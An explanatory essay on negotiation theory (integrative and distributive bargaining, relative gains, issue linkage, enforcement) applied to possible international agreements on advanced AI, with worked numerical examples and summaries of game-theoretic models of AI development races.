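# When international bargains over advanced AI can leave every side better off

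## What makes a negotiation integrative or distributive?

Integrative bargaining enlarges the total gain, so that all parties can end up better off than without a deal. Distributive bargaining divides a fixed total, so one party's gain is another's loss. The distinction comes from research on American labour disputes, and scholars of diplomacy now apply it to trade, war and pollution. It is relevant to advanced artificial intelligence because governments could bargain over access to computing power, shares of the benefits, ways of checking compliance, and work on safety together. Whether rivals can all gain from such a bargain depends on which issues it covers, how differently they value those issues, and what each expects if the talks fail.

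### Four processes at one table

Richard Walton and Robert McKersie set out the distinction in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), drawing largely on transcripts of labour talks and partly on inside information. According to MIT Sloan's *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, McKersie asked Seymour Kahan of the United Automobile Workers if he could sit in on the union's private meetings during its talks with the International Harvester Company. Kahan refused but agreed to brief him after each meeting, and McKersie held similar interviews with someone on the company's side.

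*Negotiating Transformation* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton, 1989) restates Walton and McKersie's conclusion that a negotiation consists of four processes running at once. In distributive bargaining, the parties settle pure conflicts of interest, and their tactics centre on gaining power and convincing the other side that they have it. In integrative bargaining, they look for common or complementary interests, which requires accurate information and some curiosity about what the other side needs. "Attitudinal structuring" means changing how the parties regard each other, for instance through gestures that build trust. "Intraorganizational bargaining" takes place within each party, as when union leaders have to win over their members, or a diplomat has to win over the ministries and politicians at home.

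A move that helps in one process can hurt in another. For example, negotiators who want a bigger share often try to stir up divisions within the other side, but if they also need that side to carry out a joint plan, they would do better to help it reach a consensus.

The same kind of dispute can also become either integrative or distributive. When Xerox announced that it would subcontract about 150 jobs, the union replied that it could not keep cooperating in a joint workplace programme while its members lost work. This looked like a conflict over who would bear a cost. The two sides then set up a study team of hourly employees, who found more than the $3 million in savings needed to keep the work in house, but only by changing work rules and accounting methods that both sides had guarded. At an International Paper plant, by contrast, management asked to phase out extra pay for Sundays, and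 the union treated the request as a matter of principle. Those talks deteriorated in ways that neither side had expected.

Some subjects seem to invite haggling more than others. Odell (2010), in *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations*, reports Walton and McKersie's finding that strictly economic items produce less integrative behaviour than rules about future rights and obligations. In the Tokyo round of world trade talks, for example, governments haggled over tariff rates but were more flexible and exploratory when they wrote new rules. The negotiation scholar James Sebenius wants to retire the labels "integrative" and "distributive" altogether. Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, an exchange between two law professors, summarises the objection that no issue is distributive by nature, because negotiators can produce a joint gain by linking even a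 division of money to something else. The two positions are compatible, because money tends to provoke haggling but the total is fixed only as long as the parties exclude other issues.

### Walk-away values and the zone of possible agreement

A party's walk-away value is what it expects to get from its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to its walk-away value. If that set is empty, even skilled negotiators cannot reach a deal unless someone changes the existing terms or the alternatives.

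*Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin 2013), a report for the American Political Science Association, describes a classroom exercise in which two sides can reach a deal by negotiating over more than price. The owner of a service station wants more than $500,000 and the buyer will not pay more than $400,000, so they cannot agree on price alone. But the owner is about to leave on a long trip and will want a job afterwards, and the buyer has to hire a manager anyway. A price of $395,000 plus the manager's job suits both. Only 39% of student pairs found that deal. When the instructions told buyers to imagine what the seller was thinking and why the seller wanted to sell, 76% did.

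Each party acts on what it believes its alternatives are, and it can be wrong. In 1977 Mexico's state oil company offered natural gas to the United States at a price equivalent to what the oil cartel OPEC charged for oil, but the United States could buy gas from Canada for less. Mexico's chief negotiator apparently took the American refusal for a bluff, and a sale that investment bankers had called a "golden deal" collapsed. Much of negotiation therefore happens away from the table, where each side tries to improve its own alternatives, worsen the other's, or change how the other sees them. Odell considers perceived alternatives a better guide to outcomes than the size or power of the states involved.

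### A worked example

Suppose A and B have two issues to divide. A values all of the first issue at 70 points and all of the second at 30. B values the first at 30 and the second at 70. If they split each issue evenly, A gets 35 + 15 = 50 points, and so does B. If A takes all of the first issue and B takes all of the second, each gets 70.

Now give both a walk-away value of 55. The even split fails, because each party would do better by leaving. The trade succeeds. Negotiators call such a trade logrolling: each party concedes on the issue it cares less about in return for the issue it cares more about. (Issue linkage, the usual term in diplomacy, means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another.)

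If the two sides bargain over a single issue worth 100 points to each, their shares always sum to 100, whether they divide it 50–50, 60–40 or 90–10. If each side has a walk-away value of 55, no division can satisfy both, because together they need at least 110 points.

The Pareto frontier is the set of deals from which no party can gain more without another losing. The even split of both issues lies inside the frontier, since both parties gain by moving to the trade. The trade lies on it, but so do many other deals. Let A receive a fraction *x* of the first issue and *y* of the second. A's total is then 70*x* + 30*y*, and B's is 30(1 − *x*) + 70(1 − *y*). The trade is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Another deal on the frontier, *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0, gives B a fifth of the first issue and all of the second, so A gets 56 and B gets 76.

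| Outcome | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No deal | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Trade, but B keeps a fifth of the first issue | 56 | 76 | 132 |
| Straight trade | 70 | 70 | 140 |

The sums are only bookkeeping, since one party's points need not mean the same as the other's. What counts is that both parties clear 55 in the last two rows. Along the frontier, in fact, A can end up with anything from 55 to about 76 points, while B's result moves the opposite way. So by finding the trade A and B have given themselves a new distributive problem: where on the frontier to settle. (All this assumes that each party counts only its own points. A state that worries about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with a rival, would look at 56–76 with more alarm.)

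A side payment is money, technology or another benefit given to a party so that it accepts a deal. If B's walk-away value rises to 75, the straight trade fails. A could still win B over by giving up a fifth of the first issue, but because A values that issue more than B does, A would lose 14 points and B would gain only 6. If A can instead offer something that both value equally, a payment worth 6 points is enough to secure B's agreement, leaving A with 64 points and B with 76.

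Adding issues does not always help, and it can shrink the zone of possible agreement or eliminate it. Sebenius's *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) uses international cases to show that extra issues can create or widen this zone, but can also give a powerful party one-sided gains.

### Trading on other differences

Logrolling turns a difference in priorities into a gain for both sides. Lax and Sebenius, in an article adapted from their book *3-D Negotiation* (2006), use the Sinai peninsula as an example. Egypt and Israel could not agree on where to draw the boundary, but Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty. They settled on a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag.

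Differences in patience, risk tolerance or forecasts can also let both sides gain. When forecasts differ, the two sides can make a contingent agreement, whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. Lax and Sebenius describe an entrepreneur and a buyer who cannot agree on a price for her company because she expects it to grow fast and the buyer doubts it. They can instead agree on a fixed sum now and a further payment if the company does well.

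Suppose the owner thinks the company has an 80% chance of hitting a sales target and will not sell for less than $10 million. The buyer thinks the chance is 20% and will not pay more than $8 million. They agree on $7 million now plus $4 million if the company hits the target. The owner expects to receive 7 + 0.8 × 4 = $10.2 million, and the buyer expects to pay 7 + 0.2 × 4 = $7.8 million. Both prefer this to walking away, even though at least one of them is wrong about the odds. The owner's willingness to accept the bet may also reassure the buyer about the company.

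Such a bet requires that both sides can observe the result, that neither can rig it, and that the loser will honor the contract after the event, when it no longer looks like a gain. Lax and Sebenius therefore approve of such bets only with proper incentives and monitoring. States have faced similar problems in talks on seabed mining, where the parties disagreed about future profits.

### Creating value and claiming it

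In *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), Lax and Sebenius replaced the terms "integrative" and "distributive" with "creating value" and "claiming value." They argued that the two activities interfere with each other, and the worked example shows how.

To find the trade, A has to let B know that it cares far more about the first issue than the second. B can exploit this by pretending to care about the first issue too, conceding most of it with a show of reluctance, and demanding something in return, which produces the 56–76 outcome. A may anticipate this and claim to value both issues equally. If B does the same, neither has any reason to look beyond the even split, which neither accepts, so both leave with 55.

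If both parties are open, each therefore gets 70 points, and if both conceal, each gets 55. If only one is open, it gets 56 and the other gets 76. A party facing a secretive opponent still does better by being open (56 against 55), so this is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, in which the selfish move is better whatever the other player does. But a party that can't tell how far the other will exploit its openness can't be sure of gaining even that one point.

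In the formal model in *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations* (Bac, 2001), parties can make misleading offers to claim value rather than create it, and the early rounds may then end in impasse. *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) presents a model without deceit. It starts from a well-known story in which two sisters cut an orange in half, then learn that one wanted the peel and the other the juice. In the model, two parties first decide together how much to spend on finding out whether some alternative beats the status quo, then divide any surplus they find according to bargaining power. Party *i* receives *wᵢ* + *qᵢS*, where *wᵢ* is its status quo payoff, *S* is the surplus, and *qᵢ* is its bargaining power, a share between 0 and 1.

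A party with a small *qᵢ* bears its own search costs but collects little of the result, so it wants to search less, and below some point the joint search breaks down. A stronger party can therefore lose by gaining more power, because it gets a larger share of a smaller total. Payments to keep the reluctant party searching leave both better off only when their positions are very unequal, in which case the better-placed party pays. This result is theoretical and assumes that neither side has private information, which is unrealistic for intelligence services. Still, it suggests that part of the tension comes from unequal power, so honesty alone would not remove it.

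Experiments suggest that people miss joint gains even without a clever opponent. Many assume from the start that whatever is good for the other side must be bad for them, which psychologists call the fixed-pie bias. Mansbridge and Martin cite a review of 32 experiments in which negotiators failed to recognise compatible interests 46% of the time. In another experiment, only about a fifth of participants offered any information about their own situation, and 7% asked the other side for any. Most of the early subjects were North American, and Greek subjects showed less of the bias, so the exact figures may not carry over to diplomats. Governments have made similar mistakes, though. American and Vietnamese officials who met in the 1990s to study the records of their war concluded that both governments had preferred a peaceful settlement in the late 1960s and that several peace initiatives of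 those years could have succeeded.

### Mixed bargains and the parties to one over AI

Most real negotiations have both integrative and distributive elements. The parties have to work out how large a gain they can make together, who gets how much of it, and who bears the cost. Odell places strategies on a continuum from purely distributive to purely integrative, and two parties in the same talks may be at different points on it. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, criticises scholars who sort outcomes into cooperation and defection, because this hides both how the gains were divided and what further gains the parties failed to achieve. The useful question about any proposed deal is how much of each element it contains.

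Whether a negotiation is integrative also depends on who is counted. Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to partition Poland in the eighteenth century, and the Poles would have been better off had the talks failed.

The main parties to a bargain over AI would be the United States and China, which have the leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time). The United States can offer access to compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), because American companies design most of the leading chips and the US government controls their export. China can offer restraint by its own developers, access to a very large market, and supplies of the processed rare earths that other countries' industries need. Each can also share knowledge about safety and accept verification, which lets the other check that it is keeping the agreement. Other governments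 also have things to trade. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. States without frontier developers can offer customers, capital, electricity, minerals and sites for data centres. Some of them could also spoil a deal between the United States and China, for instance by hosting compute that it does not cover.

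## When can rival states gain together?

If someone sells a service station in return for cash and a job, a court can hold the buyer to both promises, but no court can do that to a powerful state. Political scientists call this absence of a government above governments "anarchy". It complicates bargaining because a state can break its word without anyone forcing it to comply, and can use what it gained from a deal to threaten its partner later.

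In the 1980s, Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and other theorists of cooperation focused on how to stop states from breaking their promises. They modelled many international problems as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do better if neither ever cheats. States that expect to keep dealing with each other can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating in response. The threat works only if they can detect cheating and care enough about later rounds, a condition known as a long "shadow of the future". These theorists valued international institutions mainly for keeping states in regular contact and helping each to see what the others are doing.

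### The dispute over relative gains

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco replied that these theorists had misunderstood how anarchy inhibits cooperation. A state may refuse a deal even if it trusts its partner to keep it, because the partner would gain more and might become dangerous. Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) quotes Grieco's claim that a state will leave or decline to join an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own gains are large.

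A simple formula captures the worry. Let each state value a deal at

*U* = own gain − *k* × rival's gain,

where both gains are measured against having no deal, and *k* is the weight the state puts on relative gains. At *k* = 0 it cares only about its own gain. At *k* = 1, if A gains *a* and B gains *b*, A values the deal at *a* − *b* and B values it at *b* − *a*. The two values sum to zero whatever the deal contains, so a two-party bargain is exactly zero-sum and no deal can please both sides.

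Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how evenly the parties share the gains. Suppose a deal gives one state 20 and the other 10. The state that gets 10 values the deal at 10 − 20*k*, which is positive only if *k* is below 0.5. The state that gets 20 would accept at any *k* below 2, so the disadvantaged state decides the matter. In general, when both states use the same weight, *k* has to be lower than the smaller gain divided by the larger. If they can divide the total of 30 as they like, the zone of possible agreement narrows towards the even split as *k* rises:

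| Weight on relative gains (*k*) | Divisions of 30 that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any in which both gain |
| 0.5 | Smaller share above 10 |
| 0.8 | Smaller share above 13.3 |
| 1 | None |

At *k* = 0.8 the original 20–10 deal fails, but a side payment of 5 makes it 15–15, which both sides accept. States that worry about relative gains therefore have a reason to insist on a balanced deal, and they have a reason to refuse altogether only if they cannot get one.

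Grieco's own formula is slightly different: own gain − *K* × (partner's gain − own gain). Dividing it by 1 + *K* gives the first formula, with *k* = *K*/(1 + *K*). So *K* = 1 corresponds to *k* = 0.5, and *k* stays below 1 however large *K* becomes. The formula is therefore milder than Grieco's description in words. In an example from Lieshout, a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60. By Grieco's verbal rule, the state should refuse. With *K* = 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is just above zero, so the state should accept.

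Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally that stands to gain far more from the alliance, because the alternative is worse. The same reasoning applies to a shared hazard, a risk that would harm every party whoever caused it. If the 20–10 deal also averts a disaster that would take 50 points from each side, the gains become 70 and 60, and both states accept at any *k* below about 0.86 instead of 0.5. The effect is much weaker if only one of them believes in the disaster.

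The formula takes *k* as given, but Robert Powell's 1991 reply to Grieco explained where such a weight could come from. In Powell's model, states care only about what they themselves end up with, but they worry about a rival's gains because the rival might use them in a war. If war would be so destructive that nobody would attack even with an advantage, states can accept unequal gains. If war would be much less destructive, the same states reject the same deal. So *k* is better understood as a state's estimate of how much a rival's gains could hurt it than as a basic preference, and it should vary with the subject of the deal. A hotline for reporting accidents gives a rival little that it could use as a weapon, while advanced chips may give it much more.

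Fearon (1998) similarly argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that relative gains block a deal only if states can neither commit to not exploiting a future advantage nor divide the gains in a way that preserves their current balance of power. Grieco's study of talks between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno's study of American responses to Japanese industrial policy, both showed governments bargaining hard for relative advantage. But Fearon found little evidence that the governments feared military threats or extortion. They may have just wanted more for their own industries. Since these were disputes among allies, they can't settle how strongly the United States and China weigh each other's gains. Lieshout expects states of nearly equal power to be the most sensitive to relative gains, which is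 a reason to expect a higher *k* for the United States and China.

### Why more parties weaken the effect

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states, and matter less as the number grows. When there are only two, each loses standing by whatever its rival gains, but when there are more, a state that cooperates may fall behind its partner while pulling ahead of every state outside the deal.

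Suppose there are five states, and each compares its own gain with the average gain of the other four. A accepts the deal in which it gains 10 and B gains 20. The other three gain nothing, so the average gain of A's four rivals is 5, and A values the deal at 10 − 5*k*. This is positive even at *k* = 1, whereas with only two states A would value the same deal at −10. A would also lose by refusing if C took its place, because B and C would then gain 30 between them and A's position would be worth −7.5*k*.

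The result depends on A worrying about all four rivals equally. If A worries only about B, the other three states make no difference. In an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. The objection has some force for frontier AI, where the United States and China watch each other far more closely than they watch other states.

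More parties can also make agreement harder. In standard models of two states on the brink of war, there is always a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016) finds that this result depends on having only two players. Coalitions are one possible reason. Suppose three states have 100 points to divide, and any two could take 80 by combining against the third. A settlement must then give each pair at least 80, which adds up to 240 across the three pairs. Since each state belongs to two pairs, the three states' shares would have to total at least 120, more than the 100 available.

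But a state that holds out in a large negotiation risks the others going ahead without it. Fearon cites the talks on the Single European Act, in which France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area whenever negotiations with Britain got stuck. Such a threat has little force against a state if the deal cannot work without it.

### Wanting a deal and fighting over which one

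States can fail to agree even if none of them intends to cheat or minds a rival's gains. Stephen Krasner studied broadcasting, the allocation of radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). For example, two neighbours whose radio stations interfere with each other both want to use separate frequencies, but each may want the better one. Krasner concluded that the main difficulty in such cases was disagreement over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, and that the states' interests and relative power explained the results.

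The choice between the 70–70 trade and the 56–76 deal in the earlier logrolling example is a conflict of this kind. B can hold out for the 56–76 deal even if it doesn't care what A gets, and better monitoring would not help resolve the dispute.

Fearon argues that states almost always have to choose a deal and then enforce it, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two a given problem is about. Expectations about enforcement also affect how hard states bargain. In Fearon's model, two states first choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out until one concedes, though the delay hurts both. They then carry out the deal, and each can cheat.

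Take the enforcement stage first. Let *z* be a state's yearly benefit from complying, *a* its yearly benefit while it cheats undetected, and *c* its yearly loss once cooperation has collapsed. Let *Δ* be the number of years before the other side detects the cheating and responds, and *r* the rate at which the state discounts the future. If cheating ends cooperation for good, the state complies as long as

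*rΔ* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)].

With illustrative values of *a* = 2, *c* = 1 and *z* = 0.5, a state that discounts the future at 10% a year will comply if the other side would respond to a violation within about 6.9 years. At a 20% discount rate, the limit falls to about 3.5 years. If a lopsided deal gives the state only 0.2 a year, the limit at the 10% rate is about 5.1 years. So patience, good monitoring and a fairly even division all make a deal easier to enforce.

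Patience has the opposite effect on the choice of a deal. If a deal will last, winning the better version brings benefits for many years. A patient state also loses little by getting those benefits later. Let *D* be the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two states' yearly losses without a deal. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

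*D* / [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)].

In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one (*D* = 1, with losses of 5 a year on each side) and both states discount at 10%. The expected delay is one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. If they discount at 5%, the expected delay doubles to two years and the chance of settling within a year drops to about 39%. As the discount rate approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit. These figures describe the slowest of several possible outcomes of the game.

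The trade talks that Fearon cites fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the key concessions only just before a credible deadline in 1967, when the American government's authority to negotiate would expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The American secretary of state John Foster Dulles applied much the same reasoning to the arms race. He argued in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return.

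The examples make the theory look more secure than it is. The model allows only two deals, and once the parties can propose compromises, bargaining theory gives no clear prediction about delay. Fearon also had no good way to measure how patient governments are, and compared cases only roughly. Border disputes, where a settlement would last for generations, often continue for decades, while central banks quickly agree on joint interventions in currency markets. This comparison suggests that an AI agreement with a fixed and fairly short term might be easier to conclude than a permanent one. But each side would have less to lose by cheating near the end of the term.

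Judging from negotiations that took place can also mislead. If governments think nobody could enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss verification, sign something vague, or not meet at all. The serious talks that scholars can study are therefore mostly ones in which enforcement looked possible, and Fearon warns that this makes disagreement over terms look like a bigger obstacle than enforcement.

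### When linking issues helps

If states are stuck on one issue, they can add another to the negotiation. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argued that linking issues can benefit every side, as ordinary exchange does, and so allow states to conclude more agreements. They noted, however, that most of the well-known proposals for linkage came from states that were strong in one area and wanted to extend their power to others. The Nixon administration, for example, got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the question to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied.

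Linking two issues can benefit both states when each gains more on one issue than it loses on the other. Suppose state A would gain 20 points from one measure and lose 5 from another, while state B would lose 5 from the first and gain 20 from the second. Each measure fails on its own because one state would lose, but together they give each state a net gain of 15 points.

Linkage can also ease the problem of relative gains. Consider a deal that gives A 20 and B 10, and another that gives A 10 and B 20. At *k* = 0.7, the state with the smaller gain values its deal at 10 − 14 = −4, so it refuses and both deals fail. Linking the deals gives each state 30, which it values at 30 − 21 = 9. Rivals that cannot agree on any single deal can therefore accept a package, provided that both carry out their parts at about the same pace.

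Linkage blocks agreement when one side would lose more on the added issue than it gains from the rest of the package. Suppose A and B have a deal worth 15 points to each, and A then insists on a concession that would gain A 10 and lose B 20. The package now gives A 25 and B −5, so B rejects it. A could offer a side payment, but B would need more than 5 points to accept. If A gives B 6, A keeps 19, which still beats 15, but B is left with only 1 and may well refuse on grounds of fairness or relative gains. If B would instead lose 40 on the concession, it would need more than 25 points, which exceeds A's entire gain from the package. The sensible course is then to drop the issue. Sebenius's *Negotiation arithmetic* treats subtracting issues as a negotiating move in its own right.

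Every added issue also brings more officials, more interest groups and more text to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that Sebenius stressed these transaction costs, as did Tollison and Willett. Conconi and Perroni's *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries that trade with each other and also pollute each other's territory. Requiring them to settle trade and pollution in one agreement makes wider cooperation more viable in some cases but not all.

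Linkage also has mixed effects on enforcement. A state that would lose several benefits by cheating on one promise has more reason to keep it. But a quarrel over one issue can then end cooperation on the others, including work that both sides would have continued for its own sake. This is a reason to keep a measure separate if both sides want it unconditionally, and to link measures that at least one side would otherwise refuse.

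### Six conditions for a joint gain

These arguments suggest six conditions under which rival states can make a bargain that leaves them all better off. The conditions are hypotheses that can be tested against the history of arms control, environmental treaties and AI diplomacy. A condition is too strict if rivals made and kept a valuable agreement without it, and the list is incomplete if rivals met all six conditions and still failed to make or keep one.

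1. The parties have different priorities, so that each can concede what it values less, or they face a shared hazard that they can reduce together.

2. Every party whose consent or restraint the deal needs expects to do better under it than its walk-away value.

3. The weight that each party puts on relative gains is low enough for it to accept its share, after any side payments. For two states with the same weight, this means that *k* is below the smaller gain divided by the larger.

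4. Each party can see whether the others are complying, at a cost it can bear, including the cost of being inspected.

5. The other parties can answer a breach before it decides the contest. Threatening to resume a race deters nobody if the cheat has already won it, which is one form of the commitment problem.

6. Each government can get the deal accepted at home by those who could block it or refuse to carry it out.

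## Is the race to build advanced AI zero-sum?

A race for something only one state can have, such as lasting military superiority, is zero-sum. But if racing faster also increases a risk they share, each state gains when the other slows down. A race to build advanced AI may combine the two. If so, how much the rivals can gain together depends on how much winning is worth, how large the shared risk is, and how much a deal would reduce that risk.

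### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that two states race for a prize worth 100 points. In a disaster, each would lose 100 points and neither would get the prize. If there is no disaster, the leader wins 70% of the time. The chance of disaster is 20% if they race and 5% if they make a deal to slow down.

If they race, the leader expects 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 100 = 36 points and the follower expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4. These are their walk-away values, and they add up to 40. Under the deal, they expect a combined 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85 points, which is 45 more than if they race.

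Let *s* be the leader's share of the prize under the deal. The leader expects 95*s* − 5, which is more than 36 if *s* is above about 43%. The follower expects 95(1 − *s*) − 5, which is more than 4 if *s* is below about 91%. Any share between those two figures leaves both better off.

More generally, the total gain from a deal is

(*q* − *d*)(*V* + 2*L*),

where *q* is the chance of disaster in a race, *d* the chance under the deal, *V* the prize, and *L* what a disaster costs each side. The odds of winning do not appear in this formula. A bigger lead entitles the leader to a bigger share, but the deal is worth just as much in total.

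| Disaster risk (race / deal) | Each side's estimate of its own odds (leader / follower) | Walk-away values (leader / follower) | Leader's shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 5% | 70% / 30% | 36 / 4 | About 43% to 91% |
| 20% / 15% | 70% / 30% | 36 / 4 | About 60% to 78% |
| 5% / 5% | 70% / 30% | 61.5 / 23.5 | Exactly 70% |
| 5% / 5% | 90% / 50% | 80.5 / 42.5 | None |
| 20% / 5% | 90% / 50% | 52 / 20 | About 60% to 74% |

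If a deal does nothing to reduce the risk, as in the third row, the race is zero-sum. The range shrinks to a single point, where neither side gains. In the fourth row, the risk is again 5% either way, but the leader puts its own odds at 90% and the follower puts its own at 50%. Together they demand 140% of the prize, so no deal exists. If the risk from racing is 20%, a deal becomes possible despite the same overconfidence, because both sides have enough to gain from avoiding the disaster. With these beliefs, the racing risk has to exceed about 16% for any deal to satisfy both.

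If the prize were worth 1,000 points and a disaster still took 100 from each side, the original deal would add 180 points instead of 45. But the range of acceptable shares would narrow to about 57% to 76%, because the disaster would matter less compared with winning. A larger prize also gives each side more reason to take risks.

All this assumes that the rivals can divide the prize. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares, because the winner's power may jump suddenly. The states could instead agree on their odds of winning. If both slow down equally and the leader keeps its 70% chance, the leader expects 61.5 points and the follower 23.5, which is 25.5 and 19.5 more, respectively, than they would expect from racing. Even states that care about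 relative gains would therefore accept as long as *k* is below about 0.76.

### Why rivals cut corners

The example takes the 20% risk as given, but in a real race it would depend on the rivals' choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of those choices. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. This AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

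If two teams race with *μ* = 1 and the highest enmity, *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(2*e*) = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. If instead each team knows both capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster is about 67% at *e* = 1 and 42% at *e* = 0.5. At *e* = 1, a team that wins with a lead of only 0.1 therefore takes a tenth of the full precautions and causes a disaster 90% of the time.

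Even at the highest enmity, this race is not zero-sum, because the total payoff is 1 if the winner succeeds and 0 if it fails. But the loser gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to care which happens. A deal can give it a reason by promising it something if its rival wins. A "windfall clause", a developer's pledge to share very large AI profits, would do this.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended it to two states whose success also depends on luck. Their decisiveness parameter, *m*, measures how reliably the better performance wins. With a lead of 0.5 on the model's scale, the stronger state wins about 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and more than 99% of the time at *m* = 10. Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state gains more from each precaution it skips.

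The two models also suggest that knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, while one that learns it is close may abandon precautions to win. With the values Emery-Xu and colleagues chose for their main comparison, open information is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

They use the missile race of the 1950s to show how a mistaken belief can speed up a race. The US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States quickly built more of its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. States that think they are losing can be dangerous, which also fits the finding in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

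In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the runner-up's tests add to the danger. Each state then spends less on safety, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. This version is closer to frontier AI, where a company in second place can also lose control of a system. But the rivals cannot make agreements in either model. In a negotiation, information about capabilities would also help each side check on the other. The dangers of openness in these models therefore do not show that states should keep their programmes secret.

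### When self-interest is enough

In the models discussed so far, a disaster is never worse than defeat by a state's bitterest enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant domain). A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system and ruins both states. A state that pauses and still wins faces no such risk. The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and it can be larger than 1.

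Suppose the winner takes everything, the leader has a 70% chance of winning when both states do the same thing, and the technology is fairly predictable (*σ* = 0.1 in the model). If *C* = 1 and the prize is again worth 100 points, the leader expects 70 points from a joint pause and 44.5 from a joint race. The follower expects 30 from the pause and 10.5 from the race, so both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

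The follower still has a reason to break the agreement. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 30% to about 66%, which is worth about 46 points even after allowing for the risk of disaster. The leader has no reason to break it, because racing against a paused follower would bring it only 64 points instead of 70. Both states can therefore gain from the agreement, but they need some way to stop the follower from cheating.

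With the same odds, the follower would keep to a joint pause by choice only if *C* were above about 2.6. Between 2.6 and about 4.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races. Above 4.9, pausing is the only stable outcome. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the 2.6 threshold falls to about 1.5. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 90%, the leader pauses whatever the follower does when *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, but the follower still races.

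Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but their model makes pausing look safer than it might be. They assume that a paused state that eventually builds superintelligence faces no risk in doing so, that the contest ends as soon as one side succeeds, and that both states know the true cost of losing control. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that governments now fear losing control more. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it is a weak guide to opinion in Beijing. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

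*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. The danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for the threshold to catch up, even without an agreement. In between, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

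Suppose two firms are level in the race. Racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, but safety work can keep up with only half that speed. The firms are then better off slowing to half speed only if racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk above 5% a year. Below this level, they would lose more profit by slowing down than the lower risk is worth, so neither would gain from a deal to slow down.

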